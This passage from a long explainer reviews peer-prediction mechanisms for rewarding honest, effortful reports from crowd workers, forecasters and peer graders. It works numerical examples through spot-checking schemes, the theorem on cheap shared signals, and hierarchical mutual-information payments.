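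Suppose a worker forecasts the probability that a photograph is unsafe. Let S₁ be the score she would receive under a proper scoring rule if it is unsafe, and S₀ her score if it is safe. Her peer misses a share e₁ of unsafe photographs and wrongly flags a share e₀ of safe ones. The corrected score is then

- [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if the peer says "unsafe"
- [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if the peer says "safe".

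For example, a forecast of 0.9 has a quadratic score of 0.99 if the photograph is unsafe and 0.19 if it is safe. If the peer misses 20% of unsafe photographs and flags 10% of safe ones, the corrected score is about 1.219 when the peer flags the photograph and 0.076 when the peer does not. When the photograph is unsafe, the worker receives the first score 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, which averages 0.99. When it is safe, she averages 0.19. In both cases, her expected score is the same as if the designer had known the truth.

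This gives the worker a reason to be honest even if her peers are not, as long as their reports still contain information and the designer has estimated their error rates correctly. It also makes her score measure her own accuracy, unlike a score based on agreement with a peer. Workers can have different error rates, but each worker's rates must be the same for every task.

The estimates require many tasks, with three workers on each. The designer also has to know, from outside the reports, which answer is correct more often, because swapping "safe" and "unsafe" throughout would fit the reports equally well. The method assumes that workers' errors are independent given the right answer.

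Liu and Chen tested the scores on seven sets of human judgements and on data from a forecasting competition. The scores ranked the judgements in much the same order as scores based on the correct answers, and came close to the forecasters' real average scores.

Wang, Liu and Chen (*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, 2019) then used such scores to find good forecasters in 14 datasets. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the top-scoring 10% of forecasters, or the top ten if that was more. Their average was more accurate than four existing ways of combining forecasts, including one based on surprising popularity. They tried five peer-prediction scores, among them Correlated Agreement, the peer truth serum and the corrected scores, and found no significant difference between them. So correcting for error rates did not noticeably improve the selection of experts, although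 it may still matter for incentives, which the study did not test.

### Letting experts give finer answers

Some workers' signals are more detailed than others'. A meteorologist may believe there is a 70% chance of sun tomorrow, while somebody who looks out the window thinks only that sun is more likely than rain. If the designer asks everyone for a percentage, the second person has to invent one. If the designer asks only for "sun" or "rain", the designer loses the meteorologist's extra information.

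Han, Ruan and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds*, let each agent choose which kind of answer to give. Agents might then choose whichever kind pays better. For example, a layman might make up a percentage, or a meteorologist might just say "sun". They describe two mechanisms that prevent this. One adjusts the payments for the two kinds of answer so that no agent expects to earn more by giving the wrong kind, and the other pays according to how much information one agent's report contains about another's. Under both, any misreport either lowers an agent's expected payment or implies the same probability of sun as the honest report.

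This seems to solve the problem of the player who types "bird" instead of "woodcock", but Han and colleagues assume stochastic relevance, which may not hold in her case. It holds for the meteorologist, because a higher chance of sun makes it more likely that other people expect sun too.

The mechanisms also require everyone to know how each group's signals are distributed, which is more than the designer has to know under Correlated Agreement. An "expert" here is someone with a finer signal, not necessarily a more accurate one, and Han and colleagues note that a bad doctor may be less accurate than a good layperson. They tested the mechanisms only on simulated data.

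### When most workers make the same mistake

All these methods treat low expertise as noise that the designer can measure, but if most workers share an error, their answers don't look noisy.

In the earlier example, nine out of ten guests judged a hotel by its lobby, and the tenth, an expert, knew its real quality. Suppose half of all hotels are good, half have impressive lobbies, and the lobby correctly indicates quality in 80% of hotels. The nine always agree with one another, while the expert disagrees with them about 20% of hotels. The simplest explanation of these reports is that the nine are always right and the expert is wrong 20% of the time. A method that estimates error rates from agreement will therefore rate the best-informed guest as the least reliable.

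The expert also has a reason to join the majority. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, she earns 0.32 on average for reporting the real quality and 0.48 for reporting on the lobby. Sorting guests into groups does not change this, because the two groups' reports are positively correlated and the mechanism still rewards identical answers. The proof that honest reporting earns the most does not apply to her, because it assumes that a worker's report depends only on her signal about quality. She can also see the lobby, which is easy to judge and on which most guests agree.

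Penalties for disagreement can even drive experts away. If 20% of respondents in the Africa example are experts, and each respondent gains a dollar for a match and loses a dollar for a mismatch, an expert who says Maine expects to lose 60 cents. She does better to say Florida or not take part.

No method of estimating errors can solve this from the answers alone, because the pattern of reports would be exactly the same if the lobby were a perfect guide to quality and the tenth guest were careless about one hotel in five. To tell the two cases apart, the designer needs other information, such as a few checked answers or the guests' forecasts of what others will say.

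## Peer grading: when agreeing on spelling pays more than judging the essay

Most of the hotel guests judged by the lobby because they knew no better, but students who can tell a good essay from a bad one may still grade each other on something superficial, because it is quicker and they expect their classmates to do the same. Large courses use peer grading because a few teaching assistants (TAs) cannot read hundreds of essays a week, and because students learn from assessing each other's work. Careful grading takes time, so the course needs some way to reward it.

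*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) argues that peer prediction is a poor way to incentivize evaluation. In most of the theory, each agent gets one signal per task, but a student who glances at an essay gets several at once, such as its length, its layout and the number of spelling mistakes. These signals take almost no effort to observe, and students can easily agree on them.

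In the 2016 model, each student can observe one signal without effort or spend a fixed amount of effort to observe the essay's quality. The effortless signal is unrelated to quality and is the same for everyone who observes it. In *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, a summary of the 2019 journal version, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) allow the effortless signal to carry some information about quality, but less than careful reading does. They concede that a large class might not settle on a single superficial feature, but argue that students who combine several would still arrive at similar grades.

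### What graders earn in a worked example

Kong and Schoenebeck show how strong the temptation can be with figures for a stack of essays. Half the essays are good and half are bad. Half are also well written, and quality and writing match in 80% of the essays. A student who judges quality is right 70% of the time, and one who judges the writing is right 90% of the time. Half the essays are long, regardless of quality, and every student judges length correctly.

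Kong and Schoenebeck do not calculate what these students would earn under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, but it follows from their figures. The payment is the probability that two students' reports agree when they grade the same essay, minus the probability that they agree when the students grade different essays. Every kind of report is favourable half the time, so the second probability is always 0.5.

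1. If both students judge quality, they agree when both are right (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both are wrong (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). The total is 0.58, so each earns 0.08.
2. If both report on the writing, they agree with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so each earns 0.32.
3. If one reports on the writing and the other on quality, the first student's report matches the essay's real quality with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The two students then agree with probability 0.74 × 0.7 + 0.26 × 0.3 = 0.596, so each earns 0.096.
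4. If both report on length, they always agree, so each earns 0.5.

| A student who reports on | Peer reports on quality | Peer reports on writing | Peer reports on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.08 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Writing | 0.096 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Length | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Honest quality grading is not an equilibrium here. If everyone else judges quality, a student earns 0.08 by doing the same and 0.096 by reporting on the writing, which also saves her from reading carefully. Once the whole class reports on the writing, a student who goes back to judging quality earns 0.096 instead of 0.32. Payments are highest when everyone reports on length, although length is no indication of quality.

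A student who has already read the essay carefully has no reason to use what she found. Suppose it is well written but seems to her badly argued. The chance that it is good is then

(0.74 × 0.3) / (0.74 × 0.3 + 0.26 × 0.7) ≈ 0.55,

so even if her peer judges quality, she does best to call the essay good.

This happens because, with these figures, one student's report on the writing matches the essay's quality more often (74%) than one student's careful reading does (70%). The payment therefore rewards the more accurate individual report, but it makes the teacher's combined grade less accurate. The teacher collects several reports on each essay, and careful readers make independent errors that tend to cancel out. The majority of nine careful readers is right about 90% of the time. The majority of nine students who report on the writing is right only about 80% of the time, because the majority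 almost always identifies the writing correctly but the writing matches the quality in only 80% of essays.

If careful reading is right more than 74% of the time, honesty is an equilibrium, ignoring the effort of reading. Suppose careful reading is right 80% of the time. Honest students then earn 0.18 each, and one who switches to grading the writing earns 0.144. If they all switched, they would each earn 0.32. Students earn more when all are honest than when all grade the writing only if careful reading is right more than 90% of the time.

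### Why a different formula does not solve the problem

Dasgupta and Ghosh's penalty stops students from writing "good" on every essay, but it doesn't stop them from grading only the spelling. Spelling varies from essay to essay, so students who grade it agree much more often about the same essay than about different ones.

Gao and colleagues prove that other formulas have the same weakness. Their result covers mechanisms they call universal, which work for any group of three or more agents and do not require the designer to know how the signals are distributed. Suppose such a mechanism can get students to report either of two signals that follow the same statistical pattern. The payments depend only on the reports, so students earn the same whichever signal they all report. If the signals are the essay's quality and its spelling, and only quality takes effort to judge, every student is better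 off when they all report on spelling.

For every universal mechanism, there is therefore some situation in which all the students do better by sharing a shortcut than by grading honestly. In a given course, honest grading can still leave students best off if those who read carefully agree often enough to make up for the effort. But a designer who doesn't know the distribution of the signals cannot be sure that they will.

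### The Africa question as a cheap signal

A grader can see an essay's spelling at a glance, and the wording of the question about Africa suggests a tempting answer just as readily. Most people who read "closest to Africa" think of Florida, so an agent can predict what her peers will say without knowing any geography.

This matters for schemes that compare answers across many tasks, because they assume that an agent has the same expectations about every task before she puts any effort into it. Kong and Schoenebeck point out that earlier work in effect assumes that a question hints only at its correct answer. A batch of questions about US states violates this assumption if each question suggests a different state.

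Suppose that 20% of agents are experts who answer "Maine" to the question about Africa, while everyone else gives the tempting answer, "Florida". Suppose also that agents rarely answer "Florida" to the other questions, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's penalty for chance agreement is close to zero. An expert who says "Florida" agrees with 80% of her peers, so she earns almost 0.80 for that answer and at most 0.20 for "Maine", much as she would under simple output agreement.

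A student who grades the spelling knows that she is avoiding the real work, while most people who say "Florida" believe their answer. More effort would help the student but might not help the others, who see no reason to look anything up. The payments are the same in both cases. Kong and Schoenebeck propose comparing students' judgements only across essays that give the same low-effort signal.

### Checking some essays and paying a flat amount for the rest

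In most courses, somebody can judge an essay properly, even if nobody has time to judge them all. Gao and colleagues therefore propose that a TA grade each essay with some probability p. If the TA grades it, the student grader's reward depends on how well her grade agrees with the TA's. Otherwise she receives a flat amount, whatever she reported.

The student's classmates do not affect her payment, so she has nothing to gain from guessing what they will say. If p is high enough, careful and honest grading is a dominant strategy, meaning it is her best choice whatever the others do. This is a stronger guarantee than a truthful equilibrium.

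Let H be the expected reward for judging quality when a TA checks the essay, L the expected reward for the best shortcut, and c the cost of careful reading. The student reads carefully if

pH − c ≥ pL, or p ≥ c / (H − L).

The flat amount drops out because she receives it either way. The formula also requires H − L to be greater than c, so that a student who is certain to be checked prefers careful reading.

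Kong and Schoenebeck's figures do not meet this requirement. If the TA makes no errors and the reward has the same form as Dasgupta and Ghosh's, with the TA in place of the peer, a student earns 0.20 for judging quality and 0.24 for reporting on the writing. More checks would then give students more reason to grade the writing. The checks reward each student for the accuracy of her own report, not for how much it adds to the other students' reports.

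Suppose instead, for illustration, that careful reading is right 80% of the time and takes effort equivalent to losing 0.015 per essay, with the other figures unchanged. A checked student now earns 0.30 for judging quality and still earns 0.24 for reporting on the writing, so the TA has to check 0.015 / 0.06 = 25% of the essays.

### Why adding peer prediction can require more checks

A teacher might expect to need fewer checks if peer prediction set the payment for unchecked essays, instead of the payment being a flat amount. Under the same assumptions, the expected payments per essay would be as follows.

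| | Everyone judges quality | Everyone reports on writing |
|---|---|---|
| Payment if the TA checks the essay | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Peer-prediction payment if not | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Cost of effort | 0.015 | 0 |

For honesty to leave the students at least as well off as the shortcut, the share of checked essays p must satisfy

0.30p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.015 ≥ 0.24p + 0.32(1 − p).

This gives p ≥ 0.775, about three times as many checks as flat pay needs. Flat pay is the same whether or not students use the shortcut, so the checks only have to compensate them for the effort. Here the checks also have to outweigh the 0.14 that peer prediction pays students for using the shortcut together.

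The teacher could also try to break the habit by checking enough essays that a single student would gain from judging quality while everyone else still reports on the writing. This takes even more checks, about 81% of essays, because that student earns only 0.144 on an unchecked essay, compared with 0.32 for doing as the others do.

Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this comparison. They first consider the case where careful reading takes no effort and there are no checks. If it is then an equilibrium for all students to use the best shortcut, and no student would be better off if everyone were honest, the combined scheme needs at least as many checks as flat pay, however much effort careful reading actually takes. The checks in the combined scheme only have to make honesty the equilibrium that students like best (the Pareto-dominant one), while the checks under flat pay make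 honesty each student's best choice regardless of what the others do.

They then show that the condition holds for every universal peer-prediction mechanism they know of, including output agreement, the peer truth serum, the mechanisms of Dasgupta and Ghosh and of Shnayder and colleagues, and the small-group versions of the Bayesian truth serum. They assume here that the low-effort signal is the same for everyone and equally likely to take each value, and that the reward for a checked essay has the form used above. For the truth serums, they also assume a scoring rule that treats all answers alike.

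### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not cover mechanisms that require the designer to know how signals are distributed, such as Miller and colleagues' original mechanism. It also does not cover Prelec's original truth serum, which needs a very large crowd. A teacher with good data from previous years might therefore do better than the theorem suggests.

The result also assumes that the teacher wants honesty to be the most attractive equilibrium. In the example with 80% accuracy, honesty is already an equilibrium without any checks, since an honest student earns 0.165 after subtracting effort and one who switches to judging the writing earns 0.144. If students reliably chose honesty, peer prediction would need no TA. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* cites three experimental studies in which people reported truthfully and one,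 the trick-or-treat game, in which they did not. This suggests there is a risk that students will coordinate on a shortcut, but it is not certain that they will.

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers the most detailed reply, measuring a peer-prediction scheme by the share of tasks a designer would have to check to motivate the same effort for the same money. In its simulations, 50 workers each labelled 50 tasks, with error rates taken from real crowd work. At a moderately high level of effort, output agreement and the peer truth serum did better than checking 60% of the tasks, and Correlated Agreement did slightly worse than checking half.

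But in these simulations, all workers report honestly, and those who make no effort give independent random answers, so workers have no low-effort signal to agree on. The results show how far peer prediction can replace checking when no such signal exists, a situation that Gao and colleagues consider unrealistic.

Xu and colleagues trace the disagreement to three assumptions behind the theorem.

- The size of the reward is fixed. If the teacher can raise it, fewer checks are enough. In the worked example, multiplying every reward by ten reduces the checks needed under flat pay from 25% to 2.5%. But the combined scheme still needs about 71%, because the reward for the shared shortcut grows too.
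- Payments add up across tasks. Xu and colleagues prefer tournaments, which rank workers by score and pay a set prize for each rank, and usually motivate effort more cheaply. But a tournament with fixed prizes does not remove the attraction of a shortcut. The class as a whole wins the same amount whatever it does, so students who all skip the reading save the effort and lose nothing on average.
- Students who make no effort all see exactly the same signal. The example shows that the problem does not require this, since students there misjudge the writing 10% of the time.

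Xu and colleagues accept that the argument could still be "a very strong critique", because signals that take little effort to observe are common outside the classroom too. In their example, people who label language models' answers find it easier to judge how authoritative an answer sounds than whether it is true.

Peers can sometimes do the checking in place of TAs. De Alfaro and colleagues propose a scheme, which Gao and colleagues also describe, that arranges students in a tree. TAs check only the students at the top, and the scheme scores each student below against one in the layer above. If the top layer has enough reason to be honest, so does the next, and honesty is the only equilibrium. In the example with 80% accuracy, a student who knows that the person above her is honest gains 0.18 − 0.144 = 0.036 by judging quality, which is enough to outweigh the effort. But students must know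 which layer they are in, and the incentive fails if they doubt that the people above them are honest.

### When the trusted graders are expensive or wrong

Because TAs cost money, Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, reduce the number of checks by letting the chance of a check depend on the grade the student gives. In their model, a student earns a fixed reward if a TA checks her grade and agrees with it, and nothing otherwise.

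In one of their examples, 80% of essays are good, students and TAs are each right 90% of the time, and the reward is 25 times the cost of effort. If every grade is equally likely to be checked, the TA has to read half the essays. Their formula instead checks students who say "good" 10% of the time and students who say "bad" 29% of the time. The TA then reads 18% of the essays if three students grade each one, and 23% if ten do.

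This works because most essays are good, so a lazy student would write "good" on all of them. Checking that answer less often also means rewarding it less often, and the two probabilities make it equally unprofitable to write "good" or "bad" without reading. For the same reason, when a TA grades an essay because one student called it bad, the students who called it good must sometimes go unscored, even though the TA's grade is available. Scoring them every time would make "good" too attractive again, and the TA would have more work overall.

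The savings apply to a simpler problem than the one Gao and colleagues raised. In the simpler problem, there are only two possible grades, and a student who skips the reading knows nothing about the essay, not even whether it is well written. The teacher also has to know how often students and TAs make mistakes. Zarkoob and colleagues extend the method to students with different error rates, but the teacher then has to know each student's rate.

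TAs also make mistakes, but random errors are easy to deal with because they reduce the rewards for quality and for writing by the same proportion. In the worked example, under flat pay, a TA who is right 90% of the time has to check about 31% of the essays, compared with 25% for a TA who is always right. Liu and Chen's corrected scores can also handle a known bias towards one grade.

A TA who takes the same shortcut as the students is a bigger problem. Suppose she judges half the essays properly and, in a hurry, judges the other half by the writing alone. A checked student would then earn 0.24 for judging quality and 0.32 for reporting on the writing. Once the TA takes the shortcut on more than about a fifth of the essays, checking every essay would not give students a reason to judge quality, even if careful reading took no effort. Flat pay with checks therefore moves the problem from the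 students to the TAs, who are fewer and easier to train but also have a lot of essays to read.

### What happens in real courses

Some of the same researchers have built peer-grading software on these principles. *Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob, Abdolhosseini and Leyton-Brown, 2021) describes how it lets TAs check a random share of essays and score the students who graded them. Teachers can also reward students for agreeing with the consensus, but the developers left this option off by default because of the theorem. They report that students in their own classes had responded to weak incentives by giving everybody high grades.

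New students start in a supervised pool, where a TA grades every essay and only the TA's grade counts. They leave it by grading accurately, either on their classmates' essays or on practice essays whose correct grades the teacher already knows. In a course on computers and society with 117 students, about 40% had left the pool by the first assignment, and the share stayed around 80% from the second assignment on. TAs wrote 460 reviews for 1,203 submissions, so the system reduced their work but still left them a substantial amount.

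The developers take the 80% as a sign that the system motivated most students to grade well. But the course had no comparison group, and it combined checks with practice essays, appeals and personal feedback, so we can't tell how much the checks contributed. An earlier study of the first version, covering three years of a large class, found that the system as a whole saved TAs time and helped students grade more accurately.

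*Students' Perceptions of Peer Grading* (2026), a research review, also reports that students became more engaged when they could lose a few marks for grading inaccurately. This supports holding graders accountable, but it offers little evidence on whether their grades should be compared with a TA's or a classmate's.

In *Scaling Peer Assessments*, Gupta, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026) studied 583 engineering interns in a large internship programme in India. Interns had to explain their solutions to a peer in a short conversation, and those who passed could then approve others. Nobody routinely checked the approvals. The platform gave points for each approval granted, although the problems carried no marks.

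Of the 238 interns whose survey answers the researchers analysed, 29% reported at least one of three problems: they had made less effort because a peer would assess them, their assessor had applied a lower standard than the teaching team would have, or they had approved the person who approved them. The rules prohibited the last, but 13% admitted to it. When asked about the whole programme, 89% thought at least a few approvals had happened without a proper examination, and 38% thought a quarter or more had.

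These are self-reports from fewer than half of the interns, and the programme did not reward anyone for agreeing with a peer, so they do not test peer prediction. They do show that students can find a convenient arrangement even when no formula rewards it. By contrast, Gupta and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which the exchange of favourable marks explained only about 1% of the variation in peer ratings. An instructor supervised that course, and several students rated each piece of work.

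Half of the interns wanted a session afterward to discuss the solutions, but only a quarter wanted more frequent or more visible audits. Support for audits was higher among interns who admitted to swapping approvals (47%) than among the rest (21%).

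## Paying separately for each level of expertise

Students in the peer-grading example could agree on an essay's length, its writing or its quality, and the payment rules described so far reward agreement on any of them alike. Kong and Schoenebeck propose paying for each separately. Under their rule, a student earns money for information about quality only if that information goes beyond what the writing and the length already reveal.

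To pay separately for each level of expertise, the designer must distinguish valuable signals from ones that take little expertise or effort, without seeing the truth. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that agents with more expertise, or who make more effort, know what agents with less would believe, but not the reverse. A student who has read an essay closely can also say whether it is long and free of typos. An expert who knows that the answer is Maine also knows that most people say Florida, while a guesser doesn't know that experts say Maine. The designer therefore asks each agent for her own answer and invites her to add the answers that less informed agents would give.

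### Information that a distorted report cannot increase

The payments use mutual information, which measures how much one person's signal reveals about another's. For two signals X and Y, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) ln [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))],

where the sum covers every pair of values. It is zero if the signals are independent. Half of the essays are long and every student judges length correctly, so one student's view of the length reveals another's completely, and the mutual information is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Two students' views of the writing agree 82% of the time, which gives 0.222.

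An agent cannot increase the mutual information between her reports and a peer's by altering her signal before she reports it. If a student replaces a fifth of her writing reports with coin flips, the mutual information falls from 0.222 to 0.138. If she reverses every report, it stays at 0.222, because anyone who knew she did this could reverse them back. She can raise it only by looking more closely at the essay. So if a designer could pay each student an amount equal to this mutual information, no student could gain by lying, whatever her peer did. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment is a version of this idea with a different measure of information, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a related measure to score language models.

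Paying for the total amount of information would not solve the problem of cheap signals, because students share far more information about length and writing than about quality. Kong and Schoenebeck instead pay each agent

Σ α_m × I(her reports; a peer's signal at level m | the peer's signals at all lower levels),

where the sum covers every level m and α_m is a weight that the designer chooses. The vertical bar means "given", so each term counts only what an agent's reports reveal about a level when the designer already knows the levels below it.

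### What the essay figures show

Kong and Schoenebeck calculate these terms for the essays described earlier.

| What the student observes | Length | Writing, given length | Quality, given writing and length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, writing and quality | 0.6931 | 0.2259 | 0.0115 | 0.9305 |
| Length and writing | 0.6931 | 0.2218 | 0.0041 | 0.9190 |
| Length only | 0.6931 | 0 | 0 | 0.6931 |

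A student who looks only at the length and the writing captures 0.9190 of the 0.9305 units, or almost 99%. Three quarters of her total comes from the length, which has nothing to do with quality. If the designer paid for the total, careful reading would earn her only about 1% more.

The relative difference is much larger in the quality column. A careful reader provides 0.0115 units, 2.8 times as much as a student who skips the careful reading. The student who skips it still provides something because her peer misjudges the writing of one essay in ten, so her own view of the writing adds to what the peer's view reveals about quality.

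*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same principle to written reviews. A language model estimates how likely one reviewer's text is, given another's. In one version, the model also receives a commonly known synopsis of the reviewed item, so a reviewer earns little by repeating it.

### Large weights on small quantities

Kong and Schoenebeck consider ten students to see how large the weights must be. Two read efficiently, and the other eight need twice as much effort to judge writing or quality. The cheapest weights that make careful reading worthwhile for the two efficient students are almost zero for length, about 0.56 for writing and about 424 for quality. These weights lead to the following payments.

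| What the student observes | Expected payment | Effort, efficient students | Effort, other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, writing and quality | 5.00 | 5 | 10 |
| Length and writing | 1.86 | 2 | 4 |
| Length only | Almost 0 | 1 | 1 |

The efficient students break even by reading carefully and would lose by taking a shortcut. The other eight would lose by grading either way, so they do best not to grade. The designer pays 10 units in total for two careful grades. The designer could pay the same total using other weights, but all of them put more than 400 on quality. Getting all ten students to read carefully would take a weight of about 870 and cost 100 units, because the designer would also have to pay the efficient students 10 each.

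A weight of 424 magnifies errors too. The designer has to estimate mutual information from reports, and if the estimate for quality is off by 0.01, the student's payment, which should be 5, changes by more than 4 units. Kong and Schoenebeck point out that payments that are correct on average are enough for agents who care only about their expected earnings. Real students may not accept payments that vary this much by chance for so little extra money.

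### When the designer knows the levels

Kong and Schoenebeck turn the formula into three mechanisms. The simplest to run suits a designer who knows the levels and has a batch of similar tasks:

1. Each agent does at least two tasks. For each, she reports the highest level she reached and her signal there, and she can add her signals for other levels.
2. To score her reports at one level, the designer selects tasks on which the other agents' lower-level reports are the same, such as essays that they called long and well written.
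3. Within that selection, the designer scores her reports with Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment for agreement beyond chance, and multiplies the result by the weight for that level.

In the earlier example, a student with honest peers earned more by grading the writing. Comparing only tasks that look alike on the surface reverses that result. Her average scores for quality are now as follows:

| What she reports as the essay's quality | Comparing all essays | Comparing essays whose writing the peer judged alike |
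|---|---|---|
| Her view of its quality | 0.080 | 0.062 |
| Her view of its writing | 0.096 | 0.035 |

Honest grading now earns 0.027 points more per essay. If careful reading takes three more units of effort than judging the writing, the designer has to pay about 111 units per point to cover the extra effort. On a single essay, a careful reader has a 28% chance of gaining 111 units, a 22% chance of losing 111, and a 50% chance of getting nothing. Over 100 essays, chance still typically shifts her average payment by about 8 units per essay, compared with the 3 she gains by reading carefully.

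Kong and Schoenebeck prove that each agent does best to report honestly if the others either report honestly or leave levels out. They also prove a property they call potency, which means that if the others each choose the level most worth the effort and report everything they learned, an agent does best to do the same. Potency requires weights high enough to make the top level worthwhile for at least two agents on every task.

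The theorem assumes that tasks look alike to agents in advance and that agents' signals at each level are positively correlated. It also assumes that an agent's signal at a given level contains all she knows about her peer's signal at that level. The essay example violates this last condition, since a student's view of the writing helps her predict how a peer will judge quality even after she has judged it herself. Honest reports still earn the most in the right-hand column. But if nobody reports on the writing, the mechanism goes back to comparing all essays, and the shortcut again pays more. The mechanism therefore depends on the lower-level reports, even though they are optional.

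Kong and Schoenebeck suggest getting superficial judgments from graders who have only 15 seconds per essay, rather than from careful readers, and paying the careful readers for what they add. A computer could also make the superficial judgments. Kong and Schoenebeck note that stereotypes about race or sex also take little effort to apply, so a designer might use the same method to stop rewarding graders for agreeing on them.

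### When the designer has to learn the levels

A designer who does not know the levels can try to infer them from many tasks. Each agent works in the same way on every task and submits her list of answers, along with any lists she thinks less careful agents would give. She can name the lists as she likes. The designer then groups the lists into clusters, so that lists in the same cluster have high mutual information with each other. One cluster ranks above another if an agent whose own answers are in the first also submitted a list in the second.

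With enough tasks to measure mutual information accurately, honest reporting becomes a dominant strategy. This holds even if the designer sorts the lists wrongly, because an agent cannot increase the information her reports share with anything else by distorting her signals. The guarantee does not cover effort. Even a flat fee satisfies it, because an agent can do no work and report nothing without lying.

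To motivate effort and identify the best answers, the mechanism also has to recover the levels correctly. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that two agents' signals share more information when they come from the same level than when they come from different levels. Their figures for the essay example don't meet this condition. Two careful readers' quality grades share about 0.013 units of information, while a quality grade and another student's writing grade share 0.0185, so the designer would have trouble seeing that quality is a separate level. If careful readers were right 80% of the time instead of 70%, the figures would be 0.066 and 0.042, and the condition would hold.

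The analysis also assumes an infinite number of tasks, and Kong and Schoenebeck leave open how many would be enough in practice. Small differences between information scores suggest that the number could be large.

### The Africa question with two levels

The remaining mechanism needs only one question, but agents have to state forecasts as probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Each agent reports the level she reached, her signals at that level and below, and a forecast of what her peers report at her own level. She can also forecast their reports at other levels.
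2. The designer scores each forecast with a proper scoring rule against the report of a peer who reached that level or a higher one.
3. The designer finds another agent who reported the same signals and deducts an amount that grows with the difference between their forecasts.

For the Africa question, the lower level could be the state that looks closest and the upper level the state that agents name after checking. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 0.95 to an informed peer saying Maine, and a guesser gives it 0.02. If the peer says Maine, the quadratic rule pays

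- 1 − (1 − 0.95)² = 0.9975 to the expert
- 1 − (1 − 0.02)² ≈ 0.04 to the guesser.

The expert and the less informed agent can both predict that Florida looks closest, so they earn about the same at the lower level. The expert no longer has to choose between the truth and the popular answer, because the designer pays her for predicting each.

The choice of scoring rule matters here because an omitted forecast scores zero. The quadratic rule in this form never pays less than zero, so an agent loses nothing by adding a forecast. Under the logarithmic rule, every forecast scores zero or less, so agents would do best to skip the optional ones.

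The deduction encourages the expert to also report Maine as her signal. If she forecast Maine but reported Florida as her signal, the designer would compare her 0.95 with the 0.02 of someone who really believes the answer is Florida. She would lose (0.95 − 0.02)² ≈ 0.86 points, multiplied by the weight the designer gives the deduction.

Unlike the mechanism of Miller and colleagues, this one also gives a guesser a reason to look up the answer, because doing so now tells her what informed peers will say. If she gives probability p to informed peers saying Maine, she expects to gain p(1 − p) points by looking it up. That is 0.25 points for someone who is undecided, but only about 0.02 for someone who is 98% sure of Florida, even though she most needs to check. To cover one cent's worth of her effort, the designer has to pay about 51 cents per point.

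Kong and Schoenebeck prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium, and that the mechanism is potent if the weights are high enough. The proof assumes that agents share a common prior and have the same beliefs exactly when they have the same signals. In the Africa example, experts differed in how common they thought their knowledge was. If two experts agree on Maine but give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80 to Florida looking closest, each would lose 0.0225 points in the comparison and have some reason to move their forecast toward the other's.

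The designer also has to rely on agents' own reports of the level they reached. Some people remember learning at school that the answer is Florida and would sincerely call themselves informed. If they make up half of the agents at the upper level, the best forecast is a 0.5 probability that a peer at that level will say Florida, which scores 0.75 whichever answer the peer gives. The mechanism then pays an expert who predicts this split no more than anyone else who predicts it.

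### Second experts and irrelevant features

The top level needs at least two agents because the designer scores each one against another. In the hotel example, only one guest in ten had found the mould. If no other guest at that hotel looks behind the wardrobe, a guest who finds it earns nothing for the discovery, although she no longer loses money by mentioning it. Expertise can also branch, as when a historian and a statistician are each the best judge of a different part of an essay. The model allows for this, but the designer then needs two historians and two statisticians for each essay.

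Agents can also agree on something that is not in the hierarchy. Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of the third letter of an essay's third word. Suppose that letter is a vowel in half of the essays, and students secretly agree to call those essays good. A careful reader has no reason to notice the letter, so nobody reports it as a lower level. The students then earn 0.5 points per essay, even among essays whose writing is alike, compared with 0.062 for honest grading. A large weight on quality gives students more reason to do this, because it also multiplies the reward for the secret agreement.

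A designer who discovers the trick can add that letter as another level, but students can switch to a different letter. Students need more coordination to use a letter than to grade the spelling, since they would not choose the same letter by chance. The mechanism therefore protects better against shortcuts that occur to everyone than against deliberate collusion.

### How well experts predict less informed people

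The assumption that experts know what others believe has a basis in probability theory. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) traces it to the law of iterated expectations. If an expert knows everything another person knows and more, her best forecast of that person's estimate is the estimate itself, so she should ignore what only she knows. The paper tested whether people can do this and found that they can't fully.

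In their experiment, 51 business students read reports on eight companies and predicted each company's earnings for 1980. Other students then read the same reports with the real earnings filled in, and earned money for guessing the average prediction of the first group. Their guesses fell between that prediction and the truth. Camerer and colleagues describe this with the formula

guess = w × (what the expert knows) + (1 − w) × (what the others believed),

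where w is zero for an unbiased expert. Payments for accuracy did not bring w down to zero, and telling students the right figure after each guess did not help either. When students traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, the bias fell by about half. Students who had not seen the real earnings guessed the first group's predictions without bias, so the extra knowledge itself caused the problem.

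Suppose w is 0.25 and 2% of guessers say Maine. An expert then estimates that 26.5% do. In the single-question mechanism, this error lowers her score for forecasting the guessers' answers by 0.06 points but gives her no reason to lie about Maine. The bias does more damage if the designer relies on experts to supply the lower-level reports. At the extreme, a careful reader assumes that anybody who skims an essay will see what she sees, so she enters her quality grade as the writing grade too. The quality grade then adds no information to the writing grade, and a peer whom the designer scores against her quality grade earns nothing for judging quality.

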